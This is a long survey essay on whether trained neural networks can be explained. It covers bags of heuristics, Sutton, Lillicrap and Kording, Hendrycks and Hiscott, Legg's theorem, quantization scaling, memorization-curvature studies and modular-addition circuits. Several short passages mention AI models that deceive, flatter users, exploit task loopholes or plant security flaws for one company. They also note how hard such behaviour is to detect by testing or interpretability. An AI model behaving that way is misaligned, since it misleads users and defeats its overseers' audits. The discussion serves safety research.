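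The author mainly claims that a bag of such heuristics is a useful model of what networks compute, and that networks handle new situations by combining heuristics in new ways. The author also claims, less confidently, that learning and combining enough heuristics could produce general intelligence and beyond. The thesis allows for planning, as long as heuristics carry it out. The thesis also fits arithmetic experiments such as those in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), which describes a heuristic that favours any answer between 150 and 180 in subtraction problems.

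The author guesses, without a supporting calculation, that researchers might find between a thousand and a million heuristics in a single forward pass, which is the run of the network that produces one token. At one minute each, a person could read a thousand heuristics in about 17 hours, but a million would take about eight years of full-time work. The author therefore expects to need language models to sort through them.

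A faithful and complete list would explain why the network produced that token. It could also help with auditing, since the author expects a deceptive model to use different heuristics from an honest one even when both give the same answer. But the list might not show what the network would do with a different input, so the author counts it as only a "weak victory". A medium victory, the minimum needed for verification, would identify all the heuristics a model uses for some class of inputs. A strong victory would identify every heuristic in the model and how they combine.

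The post also quotes an earlier prediction by Rohin Shah that heuristics would become more general as AI improved but would still not divide naturally into a goal, a world-model and a search. If he is right, Wentworth's plan to retarget the search would not work.

The author admits that some versions of the thesis are unfalsifiable, because a large enough bag of simple functions can reproduce any computation. For example, in a discussion of shift ciphers, which move each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, one commenter cited evidence that GPT-4 decodes small shifts better than large ones as a sign that it was following an algorithm. The author replied that the model might have a heuristic for moving a letter by one place and a limited ability to repeat it. The evidence for the thesis may also be biased, since researchers can find simple heuristics more easily than complicated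 structures.

The author thinks it is easier to test the narrower claim that people will be able to understand networks once researchers have broken them down into heuristics. A commenter objected that this claim doesn't follow from the thesis. Logic gates are easy to understand. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. But a computer built from logic gates is almost impossible to understand at that level. A complete list of its gates and wires would not make it obvious whether the computer was playing chess or editing a photograph.

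In reply, the author conceded that the claim doesn't necessarily follow, but expected automated tools to do much of the interpretation. The author also thought people would probably have to consider fewer heuristics at once than there are gates in a modern computer, and argued that, at a minimum, the bag of heuristics should be much easier to interpret than the original network.

The thesis doesn't specify how the heuristics are connected, which determines how many of them people would have to consider at once. Engineers can explain a computer because they designed it in levels. Gates form adders, adders and other units form a processor, and someone working at one level can ignore most of the detail below it. The commenter suggested limits that would make the thesis a testable hypothesis about networks. For instance, each heuristic might depend on fewer than five earlier ones, influence fewer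 than five later ones, and have inputs and outputs of no more than 30 bits. A network this sparse would be much closer to Simon's building, and a researcher could study one heuristic while considering only a few others. The author agreed that such limits would make a stronger hypothesis but wanted more experiments before committing to any.

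## The view that learned intelligence has no short description

Supporters of the no-short-description view expect trained networks to be harder to understand than a collection of simple heuristics with only a few connections each. A description of such a collection might be very long, but people could still read it piece by piece. Supporters argue that the world contains an enormous amount of unrelated detail, that any system able to cope with it must also contain a great deal of detail, and that training mixes this detail together instead of organizing it.

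### The contents of minds

Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) is a well-known statement of this idea. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), looks back over 70 years of AI research. Researchers repeatedly made quick progress by building their own knowledge into programs, but simpler methods that used more computing power later did better. In chess, deep search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Go followed the same pattern about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on facts about words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract.

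Sutton concludes that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex". He argues that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects or symmetry, because these belong to an outside world of endless complexity. He concludes that developers should build in only methods for discovering things, such as search and learning.

The history is stronger support for Sutton's advice about building AI than for his claim about minds. It shows that programmers do badly when they try to write the contents of a mind by hand, but it doesn't show that nobody can read those contents after training. For example, Sutton notes that computer vision has abandoned hand-written methods that searched for edges. Yet Dario Amodei's essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* describes a car detector, found by researchers inside a trained vision network, that looks for wheels at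 the bottom of a car. A programmer could have thought of that rule, although the network learned it in training.

The AI researcher Timothy Lillicrap and the neuroscientist Konrad Kording apply a similar idea to explanation in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019). Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students can learn what that code does in a course. But the trained network has millions of weights, and nobody can say how they distinguish a cat from a dog except by pointing to the arithmetic. Lillicrap and Kording suggest that a useful description of a trained network would let programmers write an equally powerful network without training it.

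They illustrate the difficulty with two games. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody knows a short rule for judging a position in Go. Any small set of rules leaves out many others that would improve a player's results, and instruction books have largely failed to capture the game. With 800 moves and 100 reasonable options for each, there are about 10¹⁶⁰⁰ plausible games. Knowledge that eliminates half of them is almost useless, since it would take more than 5,300 such halvings to get down to one.

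Addition modulo a million has a trillion cases and a rule that fits on one line, so the number of possible games doesn't by itself show that Go has no short description. Lillicrap and Kording have a better argument, based on ordinary knowledge. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that they are red in a famous song. Nobody is born knowing these facts or could work them out from a general principle. People know roughly 30,000 kinds of objects and store more than a megabyte of information about their own language. The argument is an everyday counterpart to Legg's theorem about predictors.

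But knowledge can be incompressible and still intelligible. A telephone directory has no short description, yet anyone can see how it works and look up a number. For a network to be unexplainable, its contents must also be entangled, so that nobody can look up one entry without dealing with many others. Lillicrap and Kording describe learned knowledge as a distributed pattern of weight changes, but the balloon example is evidence only of how much there is to know.

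Lillicrap and Kording recommend that neuroscientists concentrate on how the brain develops and learns, because the rules for development and learning may be all that has a compact description. AI developers could similarly study how the architecture, data and loss shape a model, which might explain why a certain kind of training tends to produce models that flatter their users. But the same code can produce very different models from different data, so a developer can't tell from the code whether a particular model is safe. Lillicrap and Kording accept that someone may yet find a compact description of trained networks. They also suggest looking for a proof that this is impossible, and wonder whether a superhuman AI might understand networks that people can't.

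### A terabyte and a paragraph

In March 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind announced that they were giving sparse autoencoders lower priority after disappointing results. The following month Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that within five to ten years interpretability would provide a true "MRI for AI", meaning a scan that could reliably diagnose problems even in very advanced models. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott responded in May with *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an essay in AI Frontiers. They argued that the field was looking for simple mechanisms in a system that doesn't have them.

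Hendrycks and Hiscott mainly compare AI to complex systems, in which huge numbers of components affect one another through weak, nonlinear connections. Such systems have properties that a small group of the same components would lack. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following every molecule, and few psychologists explain behaviour by adding up the contributions of individual neurons. People can't fully explain even their own decisions. A driver may be unable to say why they chose one parking space over the next, because many small influences affected the choice. Hendrycks and Hiscott think it is only an assumption that an AI's reasoning consists of steps people could follow.

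Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that advanced models are too large to explain in a paragraph. A model's weights take up terabytes and a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte, so the explanation would have to compress the model by a factor of more than a billion. If this were possible, engineers could probably have built a much smaller model. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of deep learning, who made a similar point in 2018. He said that if there were simple rules for deciding whether a picture contains a pedestrian, people would have solved the problem ages ago.

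This is a good argument against a one-paragraph explanation, but interpretability researchers such as Olah don't expect one. The size of the file is also only an upper limit on how much there is to explain. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used many thousands of weights to do a sum whose rule can be written in nine characters. Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves observe that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers. They take this as a sign that individual components matter less than their organisation, but it also suggests that some of the terabyte is redundant.

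Their argument about rare cases is harder to answer. A short explanation keeps the main patterns and loses the exceptions, but much of a model's complexity handles situations in which no simple rule gives the right answer, and those situations are often the dangerous ones. If a model has a million conversations a day, an explanation that correctly predicts its behavior in 99.9% of them is wrong about a thousand a day, and there is no reason to assume that those thousand are harmless.

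Hendrycks and Hiscott add that interpretability has a poor record:

- Saliency maps highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. Researchers found that some of these maps barely changed when they set layers of the network to random values.
- A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but on a different dataset it responded most strongly to other kinds.
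- Researchers at DeepMind spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, that handled one task. These parts performed worse after a slight change in the task's format.
- Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

The saliency maps are weak evidence against mechanistic interpretability, since they show which inputs matter and don't describe the computation. The Chinchilla result is more relevant, because we would expect it if each mechanism researchers isolate is only part of a larger tangle. Amodei describes a more encouraging experiment, in which one team deliberately introduced a fault into a model, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and several other teams found it. Some used interpretability tools productively, although it is unclear from his account whether they would have failed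 without them.

Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to study models from the top down, using representation engineering, which takes patterns of activity across many neurons as its basic unit. A researcher might compare a model's activations when it gives true and false answers, find a pattern that separates the two, and strengthen or weaken it. Hendrycks and his collaborators have used this approach to make models more honest and more resistant to attack, and to remove knowledge with dangerous uses. It overlaps with research on features, because a feature such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge is also a pattern across many neurons. But a top-down researcher can start with one concept and look for its pattern without trying to explain the rest of the network.

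The argument about rare cases also applies to this approach, since a single pattern for honesty leaves out most of what happens when a model answers honestly. Lillicrap and Kording expect high-level summaries of the brain to be useful for some purposes, such as predicting eye movements, but not to reproduce abilities that depend on detailed knowledge of the world. They argue that physicists can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure because its atoms are interchangeable and have short memories, while a brain cell may be unique and have a memory going back to the animal's birth.

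Whether a broad measurement of a model's activations can detect a dangerous tendency depends on how widely the tendency affects them. A general willingness to deceive might affect enough activations to be detected, but a habit of adding a security flaw to code written for one particular company might not show up until someone mentioned that company.

### Word and TeX

The no-short-description view came up in March 2026 in a discussion of Zack M. Davis's *Corrigibility and the Frontiers of AI Alignment* (2026) on the forum LessWrong. In the post's prologue, Davis imagined engineers who understood what every part of the brain does and could write code to do the same work "in pure form". One commenter objected that this pure form probably doesn't exist.

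The commenter began with a complaint by the computer scientist Alan Kay, who had estimated that Microsoft Windows and Office contain about 400 million lines of code and blamed bad engineering. TeX, a typesetting program that can produce professional mathematics books, is far shorter; the commenter guessed 15,000 to 150,000 lines. But TeX can be short because its users have to learn its rules and format their documents accordingly, which most people hate doing. Microsoft Word lets users put almost anything anywhere, including a spreadsheet in the middle of a letter, so its code has to handle a vast number of combinations.

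The commenter thought that language models are large for the same reason. People don't write according to a fixed system, so a model that predicts their text needs a huge library of facts, statistics and ad hoc rules. Training mixes these with the program's logic, making them hard to separate. The only clean description would be of the training procedure and its objective. Like Minsky, the commenter wrote that there is no trick, but meant that researchers won't find a master algorithm to extract from the network.

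Some people expect the world to have a short description because the laws of physics do. The commenter replied that a program for the universe would also need to specify its state after the Big Bang, making it enormous. The commenter also didn't think it was an accident that 400 million is roughly the number of weights in a small GPT-2 model. This argument is weaker because a line of code and a weight are very different units, and GPT-3 has 175 billion weights.

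Another participant pointed out that programmers could build Word only because it reuses simple abstractions, such as parsers, which work out the structure of a text. Most of the messy details matter only locally, so someone who wants to change one part of Word can learn its overall structure and a few relevant details, much as one thermometer per room was enough in Simon's building. However, the participant acknowledged that language models are different, because nobody can write one like GPT-3 by hand or understand an arbitrary part of it. Ordinary training doesn't organise a model so that people can work on it, as Word's engineers did with its code.

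A third participant mentioned the clean structures that researchers have found inside messy networks. Some language models, for example, represent the days of the week as points on a circle, so counting four days forward from Friday corresponds to moving four steps around the circle to Tuesday. The participant admitted that the rest of the network was still a "huge murky mess", but argued that the confusion was in people's understanding, not in the network. The original commenter disagreed, saying that if nothing shorter than 500 million numbers can capture how a network is organised, no readable series of English sentences will either.

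The circle shows that at least some of what a network learns has a short description. But the days of the week are unusually orderly, and most facts about balloons have no such pattern for a network to use. The commenter mainly doubted that a much more legible way to build AI had been available all along, and didn't deny that people could understand individual phenomena.

### Explaining enough for a purpose

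Lillicrap and Kording want a description good enough to replace training, but many practical questions can be answered with much less. Suppose the last step of a network changes every number above 100 to 100. Its output can never exceed 100, which is easy to prove even if the rest of the network has no short description. Similarly, a programmer can fix the way Microsoft Word prints a page without knowing how it checks spelling.

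Amodei likewise says that interpretability is "not an all-or-nothing matter", because each advance makes it easier to find problems. He reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more. On those figures, Anthropic had found about 3% of the features at most. Those features could be enough to explain a particular mistake if they included the relevant ones.

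Understanding 3% of the model's features would not be enough to show that it never manipulates anyone. The proof about the number 100 is short because every output has to pass through the same final step. Nobody knows of a similar step for manipulation, so a researcher would have to rule out every way the model could manipulate someone, including ways that involve the other 97% of its features.

### Safety without detailed understanding

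If the no-short-description view is right, developers will need a basis for safety other than a detailed understanding of how their models work. Hendrycks and Hiscott are optimistic because they think developers can set safety objectives and then measure and adjust a model's representations directly. The commenter who compared models to Word also thought there were ways to make AI safe without precise interpretability, but didn't describe them in the discussion. They expected any guarantees to be looser than those for a rocket launch, where engineers can calculate the rocket's position at a given time. Developers might be able to show only that a system would end up within an acceptable range.

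Another participant found this alarming. If people can't understand an AI well enough to trust it, they would give up their position as the most intelligent beings around without knowing what would follow. Developers can test how a model behaves, but Amodei compares testing for deception to asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers may be informative, but nobody should rely on them. Developers could also impose limits like those Drexler proposed for AI services, but restricting a model's access to the outside world would also prevent it from doing much of the work people want from it.

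## How long a faithful explanation must be

The three views imply explanations of very different lengths. The terabytes a model takes up are only an upper limit on that length. Some people think a mathematical theorem sets a lower limit, and experiments on trained models give rough estimates between the two.

### Legg's theorem

The theorem Shane Legg proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) is narrower than the version cited in the replies to Byrnes. In the theorem, a predictor is a program that reads the beginning of an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and guesses the next digit. It can use unlimited time, memory and data. It learns a sequence if, after some point, it never guesses wrong again. The complexity of a sequence is its Kolmogorov complexity, here the length of the shortest program that prints it. Legg showed that a predictor able to learn every sequence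 of complexity up to *n* must itself have a complexity of at least about *n*.

For any predictor, the proof constructs a program that runs the predictor on the digits so far and prints the opposite of its guess. Suppose the predictor guesses 0 at the start and afterwards guesses that the last digit will repeat. The program prints 1, the predictor then guesses 1, the program prints 0, and so on. The predictor gets every digit wrong, even though the resulting sequence, 101010…, is one of the simplest.

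The contrary program is the predictor plus a little code to flip its output, so the sequence it prints is at most slightly more complex than the predictor. If the predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n*, a sequence that defeats it must be more complex than *n*. The predictor's own complexity therefore can't be much below *n*.

Legg also proved that beyond a certain complexity nobody can prove that a predictor has this ability. Suppose such a proof existed for *n* = 1,000,000. A short program could go through all possible proofs in order, stop at the first one showing that some predictor learns every sequence up to that complexity, and print the predictor. Apart from a fixed amount of code, the program needs only the number 1,000,000, which takes about 20 bits. But by the first theorem, no program much shorter than a million bits can print the predictor, so the proof cannot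 exist. Legg estimates that such proofs become impossible when *n* is around 1,000.

### Must better AI be harder to interpret?

The theorem is weak support for the claim that AI will inevitably become harder to interpret as it improves, because it concerns the worst case. It applies to predictors that succeed on every sequence up to some complexity, including sequences built to defeat them. A simple predictor can still learn some extremely complex sequences. For example, one that always guesses 0 will eventually be right about a sequence that starts with a million random digits and continues with zeros forever.

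Legg describes one short predictor that learns every sequence whose *n*th digit a program can generate in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, which is a generous limit. It runs all programs up to a certain length for a limited time and copies the first one that fits the data. This would be far too slow to use, but it means that any sequence requiring a complex predictor is practically impossible to compute, so ordinary text is unlikely to require one.

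The theorem also applies to the learner before it has seen any data. For a language model, that is the training code and the untrained network, which programmers can describe briefly. Training then adds information from the data to the weights, and the theorem sets no limit on how much. The argument that a trained model must be complicated therefore has to be based on the information the model needs, such as Byrnes's facts about tires.

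The second theorem concerns only one very ambitious claim about a predictor, that it will learn everything up to a high complexity. People can still prove more modest claims about complicated programs, as Gross and colleagues did when they proved a minimum accuracy for their small networks.

### Counting units of skill

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed a theory that makes it possible to estimate the length of a catalogue of a model's abilities. They wanted to explain why the loss of language models falls so smoothly as developers add weights, even though some abilities appear suddenly. Their theory has three assumptions:

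- Knowledge and skills come in indivisible units, which they call quanta. One unit might retrieve a fact and another might continue a numbered list. A model either has a unit or lacks it.
- Some units help with prediction more often than others, and models learn the most useful ones first.
- The frequencies follow a power law. The *k*th most useful unit helps on a share of the data proportional to 1/*k*^(α+1), where α is a positive number.

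A larger model learns more units. Each one produces a small, sudden improvement, and the average of many such improvements looks smooth. Michaud and colleagues call these units quanta and compare them to the agents in Minsky's *The Society of Mind*. They write that if they are right, understanding a network "reduces to enumerating its quanta".

Suppose researchers explain the units one at a time, starting with the most useful. After *n* units, the share of the model's work they haven't explained is the combined frequency of all the remaining units:

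U(n) = Σ_{k>n} k^−(α+1) ÷ Σ_{k≥1} k^−(α+1) ≈ c · n^−α

The first sum is close to the area under the curve beyond *n*, which is n^−α/α. The constant *c* is between about 0.75 and 1 for the exponents discussed here, so a rough calculation can leave it out.

If α is one half, the unexplained share is 1/√*n*, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many units. A hundred units cover 90% of the model's work, 10,000 cover 99%, and a million cover 99.9%.

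Real exponents may be much lower. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia, a family of open language models, on about ten million tokens and found that it fell with model size at an exponent of 0.083. This exponent should equal α if every unit takes up the same number of weights.

They also tried to find the units directly. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and calculated how each weight would have to change to improve each prediction. They then grouped together the tokens that called for similar changes, on the theory that the model uses the same machinery for them. One group contained numbers that continued a sequence. The sizes of the groups fell off with a slope of −1.24, which implies an α of 0.24, although the researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. Leaving out *c*, these exponents give very different catalogues:

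| Exponent α | Units for 90% | Units for 99% | Units for 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (illustration) | 100 | 10,000 | 1 million |
| 0.24 (from group sizes) | 15,000 | 220 million | 3 trillion |
| 0.083 (from Pythia's loss) | 1 trillion | 10²⁴ | 10³⁶ |

No model with a few billion weights could hold a trillion units. The large numbers count everything that would help predict text, but researchers need to explain only what a given model has learned, and it hasn't learned most of those units. Suppose a model has learned the million most common units and α is 0.083. The most common 80,000 or so would account for 90% of the model's unit use, but covering 99% would take about 760,000, or three quarters of the total. If α were 0.5, about 5,000 would be enough to cover 99%. So when α is low, researchers who want high coverage can't save much work by concentrating on the most common units.

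### Later tests of the theory

These estimates depend on the assumption that abilities come in units, which Michaud and colleagues called probably their riskiest. It held in an artificial task they designed with 500 subtasks, where networks mastered each subtask abruptly while the average loss fell smoothly. In the Pythia models, the loss on some tokens also dropped at one model size, but the loss on most tokens fell at several sizes. The researchers suggested that predicting those tokens depends on several units, but acknowledged that a gradual process might be a simpler explanation.

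The best evidence for sudden steps comes from *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tracked the loss on individual tokens in context across more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion weights. A typical token's loss stayed level, dropped quickly and then levelled off. Many losses dropped early in training and progressively fewer dropped later, roughly following a power law. The researchers could reproduce the rate at which the overall loss fell by using the timing of these drops and one typical shape for them.

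This fits the idea that a smooth curve can hide many small jumps. But a sudden drop in the loss on one token only shows when the model became able to predict that token, not that it acquired a skill or a part researchers could isolate.

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticises the theory for treating skills as independent when some may build on others. It adds that the units researchers discover often don't correspond to interpretable skills. If units depend on one another, a list of them is not a complete explanation, just as a list of Minsky's agents doesn't explain what Builder does.

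A power law is also poor evidence for units, since other theories predict one. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) derives the exponent for the amount of training data without assuming discrete skills. It uses two properties of text: how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades as they get further apart, and how quickly extra context reduces uncertainty about the next token.

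The quantization model predicts the effect of training time less accurately than the effect of model size. For Pythia, it implies an exponent of about 0.077 for the number of training steps, higher than the measured values of 0.037 to 0.06. In the artificial task, its prediction of 0.29 was too low, since the measured exponent was 0.45. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model usually underestimates this exponent.

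Michaud's later work with Simon, Kunin and colleagues has a different aim. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) argues that researchers can find simple mathematical laws for overall quantities such as the loss. The theory it proposes would not describe everything, since a map at the world's full resolution would be as big as the world, and it would put accurate predictions of average behaviour ahead of worst-case guarantees. Such a law could fit on one line, but it would leave open whether a particular model has learned to do something dangerous.

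### How much a model can memorise

A long catalogue would be less of an obstacle if it were mostly facts that the model looks up in the same way, like entries in a telephone directory. So it matters how much of a model is stored information and how much is procedure.

In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues measured how much information a language model can store. They trained small models, with 100,000 to 20 million weights, on strings of random tokens, which have no patterns to learn and so can be predicted only by memorising them. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, or 704 bits of information. The researchers calculated how many bits someone with access to the trained model would still need to write the strings down, and counted the bits saved as memorised information.

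As they added strings, the total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight with 32 bits of precision instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra bits did not hold extra data. The figure varies across studies. Allen-Zhu and Li estimated about 2 bits in 2024, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 in a similar experiment with small networks and random labels.

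If 3.6 bits per weight also holds for larger models, one with 8 billion weights could store about 29 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. At Nielsen's rate of one bit per letter, that is as much text as nearly 7,000 copies of the King James Bible. Meta trained a model of that size on 7 terabytes of text, about 2,000 times the 3.6 gigabytes it could store, so the model could have memorised only a small part of it.

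When Morris and colleagues switched to ordinary text, models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity. With still more text, they memorised less about each passage and got better at predicting new ones. The researchers suggest that a model at capacity has to save space by sharing information between passages. This gives some hope to people looking for short explanations, since pressure to save space favours general patterns. But capacity is only a limit on what a model could memorise, and the experiments don't show what proportion of an ordinary model consists of facts.

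### Separating facts from reasoning

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire tried to separate memorization from reasoning inside a trained model. They used the curvature of the loss, which measures how sharply predictions get worse as the weights move in a particular direction.

For a single memorised passage, some directions have very high curvature, because a small change along them destroys the memory. Different passages depend on different directions, so averaging curvature over many inputs puts widely shared mechanisms at the top of the ranking and individual memories near the bottom. For example, if one direction has a curvature of 1 for each of 1,000 inputs, and another has a curvature of 100 for one memorised passage and zero for the other 999, their averages are 1 and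 0.1.

The researchers applied this to OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion weights. They estimated average curvature from about 20 million tokens, then divided weight tables in three of its 32 layers into components and ranked the components. They kept the highest-ranked ones, which accounted for 60% of the total curvature, and deleted the rest.

Before the edit, the model could complete 99.9% of a set of memorised passages word for word. Afterwards it completed 3.4%. On famous quotations, which the researchers hadn't used in choosing the edit, the figure fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. The model also became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Other abilities suffered to very different degrees:

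| Kind of task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The model retained common facts better than rare ones. Its accuracy on the largest cities of countries changed little, while its accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78%. The contrast between answering from memory and answering from a supplied text is the most useful result for interpretability, because it suggests that a model can lose a fact without losing the ability to reason about it. This is one half of a double dissociation, and the other half would be an edit that damages reasoning but leaves recall intact.

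In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) tested the method on networks small enough that they could calculate each layer's curvature exactly. They added 500 images of random noise, with random labels, to an image classifier's training set. With only about 45 directions kept in the first layer, the network had nearly full accuracy on real images but recognised fewer than 30% of the noise images. They found no such separation in the last layer.

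In another experiment they gave 10% of the images wrong labels. Across the network as a whole, they could separate the memorised errors from the general skill when they measured curvature on correctly labelled images only, but not when they included the wrongly labelled ones. The method may therefore work best for people who already know which data the model had to memorise, and it would be hard to sort trillions of tokens of text in this way. Bernstein and colleagues still think their results support the possibility of "intelligent yet ignorant" models, which could reason without particular knowledge, but they caution that the pattern may differ in larger networks.

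If such a division holds in large models, researchers could explain the shared machinery in detail and look up the facts when needed. But curvature ranks components by how widely a model uses them, which doesn't quite separate procedures from facts. Arithmetic is a procedure, yet the edit harmed it more than factual recall. In one word problem, the edited OLMo-2 repeated the original model's reasoning exactly, then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues could not tell whether the edit had removed memorised sums or precise machinery that few other tasks use.

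## How networks do arithmetic: learned algorithms and collections of rules of thumb

Researchers would need to know how models add before they could find out what Merullo and colleagues removed when their edited model began to add incorrectly. Arithmetic is a useful test case for the three views because it has exact procedures, so researchers know what to look for. It also has many shortcuts. For example, the sum of two odd numbers is even, and 48 + 31 must be near 80. A network could learn a procedure that works for every sum, or many shortcuts like these.

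### Addition on a dial

The best-understood example is a one-layer network that Nanda and colleagues trained to add modulo 113. It has four attention heads and 512 neurons, and it adds numbers by treating them as angles.

An ordinary clock works the same way. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 10 o'clock is at 300 degrees, and adding three hours turns the hand another 90. The total is 390 degrees, a full turn plus 30, so the hand points to 1.

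The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, and combines them with two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

The angle for 10 has a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of −0.87. The angle for 3 has a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1. The first identity gives 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87, and the second gives −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. These are the cosine and sine of 30 degrees, the position of 1 o'clock.

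The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The right answer scores 1. On a 12-hour dial the hours on either side of it score 0.87, but on a dial with 113 positions they would score 0.998, so a tiny error could change the answer. The network avoids this by using five dials at once. Adding 1 moves the hand 14 places on the first dial, and 35, 41, 42 and 52 places on the others.

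For 100 + 50, the right answer is 37, which scores 1 on all five dials. If the dials count equally, its total is 5. The next number, 38, scores 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97, for a total of about −2. Each dial alone is a poor guide to the answer, but adding their scores identifies it clearly.

Nanda and colleagues checked this account by altering the network. Removing any of the five frequencies from its output made its predictions much worse, while keeping only those frequencies reduced the loss by 70%. Replacing 433 of the neurons with short formulas that each used a single frequency raised the loss by only 3% and didn't change the accuracy.

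### Memorising first

The network did not use this method from the start. It soon answered all of its training pairs correctly but still failed on most others. Its accuracy on new pairs rose to nearly 100% only after around 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. According to Beckmann and Queloz, someone discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on vacation.

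Nanda and colleagues followed the change by measuring how well the network did with only the five frequencies, and how well it did without them. They found three phases:

- For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs.
- Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the trigonometric circuit grew, but the loss on new pairs barely changed.
- Between 9,400 and 14,000 passes, the memorised answers faded and the network suddenly began to get new pairs right.

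The researchers attribute the change to weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights during training. The trigonometric circuit needs smaller weights than the memorised table, so weight decay favours it. Networks trained without weight decay or a similar pressure did not grok. This supports the idea that pressure to economise can lead a network to a compact procedure. Someone who tested only the network's answers after 9,000 passes would have missed an algorithm that was already mostly in place.

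Multiplication modulo 113 at first looked much messier, because when researchers broke the network's activity down into the same kinds of waves, they found nearly every frequency instead of five. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the choice of waves. If each number is rewritten as a power of some fixed number, multiplying means adding exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, 6 is 3³ and 4 is 3⁴, so their product is 3⁷, which equals 3 because 3⁶ is 1. Multiplying 6 by 4 directly gives 24, which also leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. When the numbers are ordered by their exponents, the network's activity has only a few frequencies, and the network turns out to be adding on dials again.

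A network can therefore look tangled because researchers describe it with the wrong variables. This weakens one argument for the view that no short description exists, but mathematicians already knew the right variables for multiplication, and nobody has a similar theory of what a model has learned about balloons.

### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that a small change in a network's design can change the algorithm it learns. They trained two kinds of one-layer network to add modulo 59. The kind with ordinary attention learned the method described above, which they call the Clock. The other kind gave equal attention to both numbers, so it had no easy way to multiply the sines and cosines, and it learned a method they call the Pizza.

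The Pizza also places numbers around a circle, but it then takes the point halfway between the two numbers. On a 12-hour dial, the points halfway between 1 and 3 and halfway between 12 and 4 are both in the direction of 2 o'clock. The point halfway between 6 and 10 is in the opposite direction, towards 8 o'clock. All three pairs add up to 4 on the dial, and their halfway points lie on the line through 2 and 8. The network can therefore work out the sum by finding which line, or pair of pizza slices, contains the halfway point.

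This method fails for numbers directly opposite each other. The sum of 1 and 7 differs from the sum of 5 and 11, but the halfway point of both pairs is the centre. Modulo 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but many nearly are. A network got only 32.8% of sums right when limited to one of its circles. It got every sum right with all six, because numbers that are almost opposite on one circle are closer together on another.

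Both kinds of network reached perfect accuracy, so it was impossible to tell from their answers which algorithm they used. Zhong and colleagues instead compared the scores each network gave to possible answers with the scores each algorithm predicts. For single circles of the Pizza network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation and the Clock formula explained 75%. So a wrong explanation can account for about as much of a network's behavior as a typical proposed circuit does in a language model.

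When Zhong and colleagues gradually increased the role of attention, networks switched sharply from the Pizza to the Clock. Some networks seemed to combine the two, with different circles using different algorithms. Many others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve. Only 34% of one-layer networks passed a strict test for circles, as did between 6% and 12% of networks with two to four layers. The researchers did not work out how the other networks add. Even a task with a very short rule can therefore produce networks that nobody has explained, and researchers cannot assume that two networks trained on the same task use the same algorithm.

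### Rules of thumb in language models

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2025), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues studied four of them: the versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, and two older models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. The problems had the form "226 − 68 =", and each answer fit in a single token.

The researchers used activation patching to look for the relevant circuit. For example, they swapped activations from "21 + 17 =" into a run on "226 − 68 =", one component and one position at a time, and measured how far each swap moved the prediction from 158 towards 38.

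In the smaller Llama model, six attention heads were enough for addition, subtraction and division, while multiplication needed 20. Three of the heads did the same job for every operation. One copied the first number to the final position, another copied the operator and a third copied the second number. Neurons in the second half of the model then produced the answer. Before layer 16 of 32, the researchers could not reliably read the answer from the model's activations.

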